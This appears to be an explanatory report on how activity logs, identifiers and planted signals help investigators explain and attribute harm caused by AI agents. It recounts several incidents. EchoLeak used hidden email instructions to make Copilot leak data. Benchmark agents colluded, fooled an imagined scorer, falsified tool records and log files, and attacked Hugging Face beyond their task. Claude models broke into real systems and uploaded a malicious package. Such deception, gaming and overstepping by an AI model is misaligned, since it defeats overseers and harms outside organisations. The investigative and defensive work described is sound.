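# Activity logs for investigating and attributing harm caused by AI agents

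## What are agent activity logs, and what did the 2024 proposal say?

An agent activity log is a stored record of the instructions a person gave an AI agent, the text the agent produced while working out what to do, the outside services it used, and what those services sent back. After an agent causes harm, people use such logs to find out why it did so and whose agent it was. A log can answer one question without answering the other. An airline may know which customer's account bought a ticket but have no idea why the agent picked the wrong date. Even if an engineer with the full log of the run spots the mistake at once, they may still not know who was behind the agent.

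*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed activity logs alongside two other measures, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. The paper uses "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and distinguishes it from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. Logs are relevant to both, because the paper proposes using them for attribution (linking an action to the agent, account and people behind it) and forensics (reconstructing what happened).

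### One flight, several records

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find and pay for a flight to San José next Friday for under $400. The person giving the instructions is the user. An AI agent is a system that acts in the world towards a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier has very little, and a language model that can book a holiday has more. By their definition, a language model becomes an agent only with scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory and tools. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system and serves it to users, and it may not be the company that built the model. The airline is a tool provider because the agent uses its booking site.

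The 2024 proposal noted that agents sometimes failed at simple tasks. By June 2026, AI had begun to book flights as well as suggest them, according to OAG's aviation technology roundup, *June 2026* (2026). In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter describes asking the assistant in the Comet browser to book a flight on Southwest's website. The agent selected the fare class, filled in the reporter's details and paused for confirmation. It then paid with the card stored in the reporter's airline account, and Southwest emailed a confirmation moments later.

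The deployer and the airline see different parts of such a purchase. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer generally has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the system, whereas a tool provider sees only the agent's interactions with its own service. For the San José flight, the division is roughly as follows.

| Event | What the deployer can record | What the airline can record |
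|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | The full wording | Nothing |
| The agent compares fares on several sites | Every page it read, and its reasoning trace (the text the model writes while working out what to do) | Searches on the airline's own site |
| The user signs in to the airline account | That a sign-in took place | The account and the time |
| The agent fills in the form | Each entry | The entries it received |
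| The user approves the purchase | The question and the answer | Only the order that follows |
| The agent pays | The click and the confirmation page | The charge and the booking |
| The airline later moves the flight | Nothing, unless the agent checks again | The change |

The column headings use "can" because a deployer may choose not to store what passes through its systems. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, without the model seeing them or ChatGPT storing them. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for an earlier service that it has since withdrawn, the system captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. If the user had changed the travel date during that time, no screenshot would have shown the change, and the airline would have had no obvious way to tell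 whether the user or the agent had entered the new date.

Other information is unavailable to both companies. If the user meant San José in California but never mentioned the state, no record includes that intention. Neither company can see why the bank accepted the card, or any computation in the model that the reasoning trace leaves out. Often, more than two companies are involved. Travolution's *Mindtrip switches on flight booking in its agentic AI* describes a service in which Mindtrip runs the agent, Sabre supplies the flights and PayPal handles the payment.

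### Why agents, in particular

Ordinary software already keeps logs, but Chan and colleagues argue that agents add a problem because they can act without a person following each step. Someone booking a flight by hand sees each step and can stop at any point. An agent can book the new flight, cancel the old one and write to the hotel before anyone looks at the screen. Testing before release does not remove the problem, in their view, because users and deployers later connect the system to new tools, retrain it or give it different prompts.

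Some harms develop slowly as well as unwitnessed. One example in the 2024 proposal is an agent that a company puts in charge of hiring over the long term. It screens résumés, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and analyses how the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, each rejection may still look reasonable on its own. The pattern might appear only after years, or only to someone comparing many companies that use such agents, and by then it could be deeply entrenched. Having the agent analyse the performance of the people it hired makes this worse, because a biased agent can keep confirming its own choices.

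Some harms come from several agents together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, automated trading programs reacted to one another's actions, and the authors expect that groups of AI agents could fall into similar feedback loops. Agents built on the same model may also share the same weaknesses. An agent can also create sub-agents to do part of its task, for example by calling copies of itself, and each one can malfunction or be attacked separately. Stopping the first agent may leave its sub-agents running, and in 2024 the authors knew of no method to tell when an agent had created one.

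These arguments all support visibility in general, but some support logs less strongly than others. Speed, for example, is at least as good a reason to monitor an agent's actions in real time as to log them. The hiring agent is the example that really needs a log, because no one could detect the problem when each decision is made.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output or request showing that an agent is involved and, in some designs, which one. An agent card can add details such as the agent's deployer and permissions. Identifiers are useful when an agent contacts another party. An airline that sees the mark, for example, might refuse the booking or ask for further assurance. But an identifier contains almost no information about what the agent does, and a correctly identified agent can still buy the wrong ticket.

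Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or tool provider can flag, pause or block an action. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, Chan gives the example that a deployer could hold payments above a certain amount for the user to review. OpenAI's cloud browser now has such checks. A second model examines sign-in requests for signs of phishing, and ChatGPT is designed to ask for approval before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

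Real-time monitoring does not require an archive, because a monitor needs to hold an action only until it has been assessed. Chan and colleagues point out that a messaging service can delete abusive messages as soon as a filter flags them, without storing everyone's chats. They also note that in 2023 some cloud companies were already offering certain customers language models without logging, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. This suits businesses that do not want their secrets on someone else's servers. But if the monitor makes a mistake and the company has kept no logs, nobody can go back and check what happened.

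A monitor has to judge immediately, so it works best on breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive information or spending over a limit. It can also flag anomalies and watch groups of agents. The 2024 proposal suggests tracking correlated price movements as a possible sign that several agents are colluding. But if the agent buys a $380 ticket to San José, Costa Rica, for a user who meant San Jose, California, the monitor may have no violation to flag. The price is under the limit, the website is permitted, and the user tapped "approve" without reading closely. The user may not notice the mistake until they reach the airport.

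At that point, an investigator could use the deployer's activity log to see whether the user named a country, whether the search results listed both cities, and what the model wrote when it chose between them. The airline's record would show only an ordinary purchase. However, logs do not prevent harm, and they help only if someone suspects the agent. If a rejected job applicant never learns that an agent made the decision, for example, they won't give anyone a reason to check the log.

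Chan and colleagues call the three measures complementary. A monitor can use identifiers to see which agents took part in an interaction, and old logs can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour for the monitor to look for.

### What goes into a log, and for how long

Record-keeping of this kind is routine in other fields, and the 2024 proposal cites US rules on aircraft flight recorders and on the records that securities brokers must keep. It defines an agent's activity log loosely, as a record of "certain inputs and outputs" and possibly of changes in the agent's state. There could be separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning, self-critique and memory. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record generated when someone uses an AI system, including timestamps and error codes.

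More recent guidance calls for logging more kinds of events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, as well as its tool calls and their outcomes. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. They want a record of everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, since an attacker may have planted something there. They also distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and how independently its designers meant it to act from how independently it acted. For each tool call, they would record whose identity the agent used. An agent logged in to a user's airline account has all of that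 user's permissions, which may be far more than it needs to buy one ticket.

Logging in practice falls short of these lists. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer record reasoning or permissions. Those are harder to log because someone has to build the system to expose the reasoning and attach the permission to the action, whereas software can copy a tool call as it happens. If the original log omits this information, investigators can only guess at it later.

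The next choice is how much detail to record. A deployer might keep only summaries or samples, or a regulator might require it to record all of an agent's behaviour. More detail helps investigators, but it also costs more, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more of the user's life. Chan and colleagues propose that detail should rise with risk, which a deployer might judge from test results or from the field in which the agent works. They suggest that an agent that trades securities might face monitoring requirements at least as strict as those for human traders. For low-risk uses, they say it may be enough to know that an agent accessed a tool, without the exact inputs and outputs.

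The principle is sensible but harder to apply within a single run. The 2024 proposal allows for logs that record only actions above some level of significance. In the flight example, such a log would include the payment but not explain why the agent bought that ticket, because the error happened earlier, when the model read a list of search results.

The paper assigns the logs to both deployers and tool providers. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's may be more informative about the effects of the tool itself. Payment protocols are starting to make some evidence available to both sides. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user can sign a set of constraints in advance, and the agent then signs the particular purchase with its own key. The merchant must check the purchase against the constraints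 before completing the sale. In a dispute, either the shopping agent or the merchant may be able to produce the signed authorisation and the receipt. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, describes these authorisations as "a durable record of consent". An airline holding one would know what the user had agreed to, but not why the agent chose as it did. The specification does not cover how long anyone must keep the documents.

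Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after an agent stops running, since its effects may be delayed. The user may also have started a second agent with the same instructions and memory, in which case the two logs belong together. Pustozerova and colleagues doubt that the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act is always long enough, because an attacker who compromises an agent gradually may go unrecognised until the early logs have been deleted. With the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, the user largely determined how long records were kept. OpenAI kept chats and screenshots until the user deleted them, then erased them from its systems within 90 days.

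Logs also need to be linked when several agents share a task. Suppose the booking agent hands the payment to a second agent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each entry should then record identifiers for the whole job, the current task and the task that called it, along with the identities of the calling and called agents, the permissions in use and the outcome. An investigator can use these fields to trace the payment back to the original request. Without them, there may be nothing to connect the two agents' logs, even if each is complete. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods do not consistently keep such links. The Singapore document makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

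Chan and colleagues offer these measures as options, not as a package to adopt all at once. They leave open how far governments should mandate any of them, and call for more study of whether the measures are feasible and how to limit the harm they could do by eroding privacy and concentrating power. They also think visibility is not enough, because people harmed by an agent may understand exactly what it did and still have no power to intervene.

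## Can logs show why an agent caused harm?

A record of what an agent did is not enough to explain why it caused harm. An investigator also has to show that the harm would not have happened if a particular input had been different or a particular flaw had been fixed. If an agent buys a ticket to the wrong San José, the user may have phrased the request badly, the scaffolding may have cut the country out of the results, or the model may tend to take the first match it finds. The investigator needs different records to test each explanation.

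*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's mistake back to the supervision and company practices that contributed to it. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it: its training data, training methods, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false content. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did. It may overlook an input, misread its significance, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice badly. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors contribute to them. The paper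 uses mental terms only to classify behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

They then match each kind of record to the causes it can test. Applied to the wrong ticket, the scheme looks roughly like this.

| Record | Causes it can test | A question about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, change logs | System factors | Did the scaffolding drop the country from the results? |
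| User's request, pages the agent read, tool errors | Contextual factors | Did the user or the website name the country? |
| Reasoning trace, responses and actions | All three groups | Did the model register that there were two cities? |

Change logs matter because some causes never appear in a conversation. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Users' chat logs could show the flattery, but investigators would need a record of OpenAI's changes to identify possible causes.

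### From a bad output back to its source

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot's language model would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into material that the agent reads as data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

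The public facts establish the contextual factor, a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. They also establish part of the system factor, since the scaffolding neither filtered out the email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving. They do not show why the model followed the commands hidden in the email. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The right repair depends on which happened, because clearer marking of untrusted text might fix the first problem but not the second.

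To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning trace. The change log for Microsoft's patch would show whether the company removed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

In the EchoLeak case, the researchers knew which email carried the attack, but investigators often have only a bad output to start from. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes such a case involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and a store of documents and then writes a report. A user complained that one report contained false information. From the log, an analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or that someone had tampered with the web pages, which left a poisoned document in the store as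 the explanation. But the log could not show which function call had let the false content in, because it did not record the individual calls through which the program loaded its documents. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have done so, and 1,518 remained after the log was used to eliminate irrelevant ones.

Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, to close this gap. It groups parts of the code by the job they do for the agent, such as retrieving stored documents, and traces how data flows between them. The analyst can then ask which code connects the document store to the model's prompt, and follow the data back to the call that introduced it. The researchers tried Origin on eight attacks against five applications. In every case, two or four queries narrowed the candidates to the correct call alone. If the application logged that call's inputs, the analyst can identify the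 file to delete; otherwise, the developers know where to add logging.

Origin relies on the program's code to set the order of steps. It handled one attack on a coding agent that chooses its next tool as it goes, but Cai and colleagues mostly leave such agents to future work. A good log matters most for these agents, because nobody can tell what they did from the source code alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

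In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared software repository. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

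METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest test so far of what logs can explain about such an event. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single run of one agent, including its reasoning traces. They also had a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

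OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. It could redact any non-public information and limited direct quotes from the reasoning traces to thirty snippets. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

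The investigators reconstructed the sequence by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agents had a cheat within four hours that let them work out the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for signs of cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer.

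The attack grew out of that work. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to make the company's server disclose files. That afternoon another agent ran its own code there. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

OpenAI had never turned on the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own servers, which held evidence of the break-in but not of the test that led to it.

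The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motives. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR used AI to tag the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. The AI analyst judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30. The earlier explanation therefore had some basis but left out the scorer. METR did not check the tags in detail, and it considers the two leading motives hard to separate because an agent might want old transcripts to learn how the scorer worked.

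These transcripts are fairly clear on the question that EchoLeak leaves open. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the terms of the 2025 framework, they understood the limit but decided badly. The impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and they were common, since an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets have no solution of the intended kind. A system factor is harder to establish. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but METR could not investigate this under its agreement.

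### Gaps in the record and unreliable readers

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a plain text search for the board's address. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action and another six to a likely author. A search for signs of a break-in tends to miss the days of preparation before it, which in this case contained most of the explanation.

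METR estimates that it obtained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost recent entries when an agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran, was reset. Agents also exchanged some messages and files elsewhere. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock or received a dated reply from a website. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

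Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Still, METR judges that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

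AI readers can also give correct answers without enough evidence to support them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this with 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The researchers had asked each agent to cite the inputs behind every action, using short labels. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3". Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to identify the record the agent had cited.

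In 28 cases, answering required a table linking the labels to the records. When the researchers withheld the table, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those claims happened to match the full log. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 matched. Checking only whether answers were correct would have given Sonnet a good score even though it was guessing. Comparing the two models' answers would not have helped much either, because in 11 cases both made the same correct but unsupported claim.

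Once the researchers added the table, Sonnet gave correct and supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Across all 64 cases, each model still gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes with or without the table. So deployers should keep the links between labels and records with the log, and investigators should use ordinary software for such questions. The experiment used one simulated bank and did not include human investigators. Yun and colleagues also point out that a citation records what the agent reported using, which may not be what influenced it.

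### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to change the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records, all small in scale. The investigators saw no successful editing of the source records in the period they studied. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an imagined scorer and seldom thought about human readers, but a falsified entry would still mislead an investigator who relied on it.

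Agents edited some log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI produced those by a separate mechanism. This suggests keeping logs outside any environment the agent controls and giving the agent no credentials that reach them. METR's findings on this point only cover the period up to 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure over the following days, and METR cannot rule out that they altered transcripts then.

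Even a secure archive protects an entry only after it arrives. If a tool result is already false by then, the archive preserves the false result. An investigator then needs another record that the agent did not produce, such as the tool provider's log of the same request.

### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

Most of METR's findings about motive are based on reasoning traces, and there are good reasons to take the traces seriously. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before they cheated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to disguise their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning.

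A reasoning trace can leave out what determined the action. Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide its intention to cheat. A model can also write a justification for something it would have done anyway.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their reasoning traces repeatedly referred to a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones.

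In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It had also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first scan had missed, and had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. That is far more material than METR had, but Anthropic's ability to run the models again mattered more for investigating motive.

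The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. If that belief explained the upload, evidence that the environment was real should have stopped it. To test this, Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence at particular points in the transcript to make the environment look more real, then let the model continue from there. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

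The same method gave more support to the reason Claude Opus 4.7 had stated. The model had recognised its target as a real company but wrote that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model had appeared to behave better still, because it stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. However, it kept going on most of the reruns, so the original log, though accurate, had recorded a better outcome than was typical.

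METR could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The figure of 97 agents out of 100 is therefore a count of what agents wrote. A rerun could help show whether they would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that no scorer was reading their transcripts.

METR's case for deeper access is strongest on the question of why an agent caused harm. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wants them to search the training data for similar incidents and, in the most thorough investigations, remove parts of that data and see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since signed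 an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who may share confidential information.

Investigators with access to a model and its training data may still not find out why it acted as it did. Anthropic examined its own models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. It found examples in transcripts from training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training had not directly encouraged them.

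## Can an agent's action be traced to the people behind it?

METR's investigators knew from the start that the agents they were studying were OpenAI's. People harmed by an agent usually know much less. If an agent floods a website with requests, the owner can see what it requested, when, and from which network addresses, but not which company's model it used or whose account directed it. The model company stores the model's inputs and outputs under an account, but when the customer runs the rest of the agent's software, the company cannot see what that software does elsewhere. If a stranger complains, the company has no quick way to find the right session among all those running at the time.

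In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) try to join these halves. They do not think agents are inherently more anonymous than people, since both leave traces in the same accounts and networks. Investigators can already trace a single case to its source by combining platform records, payment trails and legal orders. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and one person can run many agents at once. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers but learned the source only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's.

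Outsiders without either company's records often cannot tell who was behind an agent's action. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a page where the nonprofit publishes notable agent activity on the public internet, includes two such cases from October 2026, both from its volunteer blog. In one, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. One of them split its code across 42 web addresses. In the other, what looked like agents searched five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery, a service that scans web pages for security threats. Both entries end "Model and operator unknown." A third October report names models, among them Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, but many customers can use the same model, so its name does not show which customer was responsible.

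Transluce's researchers have sometimes used circumstantial evidence to name the company behind an agent's actions. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) linked attempted break-ins at two public data providers to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched activity OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported crude hacking attempts against Library and Archives Canada. The tactics again resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not think they could attribute the attempts with confidence.

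### Identifiers and agent cards

Under the 2024 proposal, a victim could quote the agent's identifier. Chan and colleagues leave several design choices open, including which outputs should carry the identifier. An image could carry it in a watermark, and a request to a website could carry it in an extra line of the header, the part that describes the request and its sender. An identifier may matter more for a purchase than for a search, and a request for computing power might need one only above a certain size.

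Designers also have to choose who can see the identifier and how much it reveals. For a bank transfer, it could be visible to the bank, the recipient, or both. It might show only that some agent was involved, which is enough for a rule that bots must disclose themselves to humans. An identifier that points to a particular agent would be more useful to an investigator.

Some marks fall between these two. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a way to identify agents without a central authority, calls them partial identifiers, meaning attributes that narrow down a group of agents without singling one out. For unique identifiers, it prefers ones generated cryptographically, which no central provider has to issue.

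A unique identifier is of little use unless someone can look up the agent it belongs to. The agent card provides that information. It could describe the underlying system, including its test results and any previous incidents. It could also record the particular agent's tools and permissions, the goals its user gave it, and whether a person or another agent started it. The names of the user, the deployer and the developers are the most important entries for attribution.

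Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a financial scam. Several people report to a regulator that an agent has cheated them. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the agent's card, find the deployer, and ask it to investigate or shut down the agent. The deployer can then check the activity log to see what the user asked for and whom else the agent contacted. This process depends on the transactions carrying an identifier, which a scammer has an incentive to leave out.

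In 2026, even legitimate agents often lack an identifier that websites can verify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only seven publish both a stable user-agent string (the text that identifies a browser or bot to a website) and a range of network addresses for checking it. Most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to those businesses.

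Only the ChatGPT agent, which has since been withdrawn, signed its requests cryptographically. A website could check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that service. The signature did not identify the customer, but the website's operator knew which company to ask.

*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise browsing agents, reports that bot-detection companies have begun to adopt the same technique under the name Web Bot Auth. It describes such voluntary systems as ineffective because some agents do not identify themselves. Many agents also use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so their user-agent strings look like those of ordinary visitors.

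*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. Anyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so even people with no bad intentions would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents, but it also lists the infrastructure for identifying agents as a problem that still needs research.

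### Placing a signal where the agent will read it

Investigators can also get information from agents by planting text for them to read. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, October 2026) describes a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service. The researchers published a preliminary report while the agents were still running, then saw signs that the agents had found it. They added text to the report, invisible to human readers, advertising a service that would fetch web data for agents. Several agents wrote to the service. One replied that it was running in a Tencent sandbox, a closed environment for executing code, which fitted other evidence that the agents were on Tencent's cloud platform. But what agents say about their own identity is unreliable. Some in the same group called themselves Claude, and the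 researchers think they were probably mistaken.

In the protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose, an authorised party, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model to act on it, so the signal is recorded in the model company's log, next to an account, without anyone having to question the agent.

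Suppose an agent runs a romance scam by text message. A victim reports it, and the police take over the victim's side of the conversation. They choose a signal, work it into their next reply, and note the time. Since they don't know which model the agent uses, they send the signal and a narrow time window to every participating model company. Each company searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the result to the police for further investigation. The police see nothing from unrelated sessions.

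Getting the signal to the agent is harder when nobody can contact it. The police then have to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next server in a range it has been working through in order, and plant the signal there with a trigger that records when the agent reads it. If they guess wrong, the agent never picks up the signal, so the search misses it.

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a customer-service agent. A random code should appear in no other session, so a match is close to conclusive, and the company needs only a text search to find it. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they placed in a conversation. In practice, some codes will never reach the model, because a voice agent may mishear one or a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page.

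Exact strings work when the account holder is not trying to hide, as with a company whose agent has started spamming people by mistake. For other cases, the protocol uses signals based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or how they frame a request. These survive rewording, but many sessions will contain any given one, such as an angry caller. The police would therefore draw several signals at random from a larger set (30 writing patterns in the tests on conversations), keep the choice secret, and ask the company to look for that combination. A trained classifier decides whether each signal is present, and a session counts as a match if it contains enough of them.

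With five signals, and nobody trying to evade the search, Chocron and colleagues obtained these results:

| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Recovery rate | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber (hacking exercises) | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery rate is the share of marked sessions or pages that the search found, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked ones that it wrongly returned. The researchers measured both rates on their own test data, and a model company's logs might give different results. A language model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to detect.

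Recovery in conversations fell to 19.2% when the person evading the protocol knew all the possible signals but not which ones were in use. Under the same conditions, recovery was 71.4% in the hacking exercises and 93.9% on web pages. Evasion can also make an agent worse at its job. In separate runs of the hacking exercises with six signals, it cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%. But a scammer may accept clumsier messages to avoid arrest, so the protocol looks weakest against scams, one of the cases where victims most need it.

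False matches are a problem even without evasion. Suppose one marked conversation and 10,000 unmarked ones are active in the time window. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 150 unrelated conversations, along with a 96.4% chance of the right one. If the company did not rank the results, any given match would be right about 0.6% of the time:

0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.006

Stricter settings help somewhat. When Chocron and colleagues used nine signals and required six, the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.20%, but the search missed about a fifth of marked conversations. In the same example, that rate would leave about 20 false matches, and a given match would have a nearly 4% chance of being right.

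The police could also repeat the exercise in a later message with new signals. If false matches were independent, only about two of the original 150 would match again. The actual number would probably be higher, because some people's conversations naturally contain many of the patterns.

A search by meaning therefore produces leads for someone to review, as Chocron and colleagues also say. They want companies to accept requests only from authorised parties, record each request, and review the results before acting. They also say the threshold for a match should depend on the consequences of an error. A list of 150 sessions might be enough to start an internal review, but it would be far too weak a basis for suspending 150 accounts.

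### Agents on private or rented hardware

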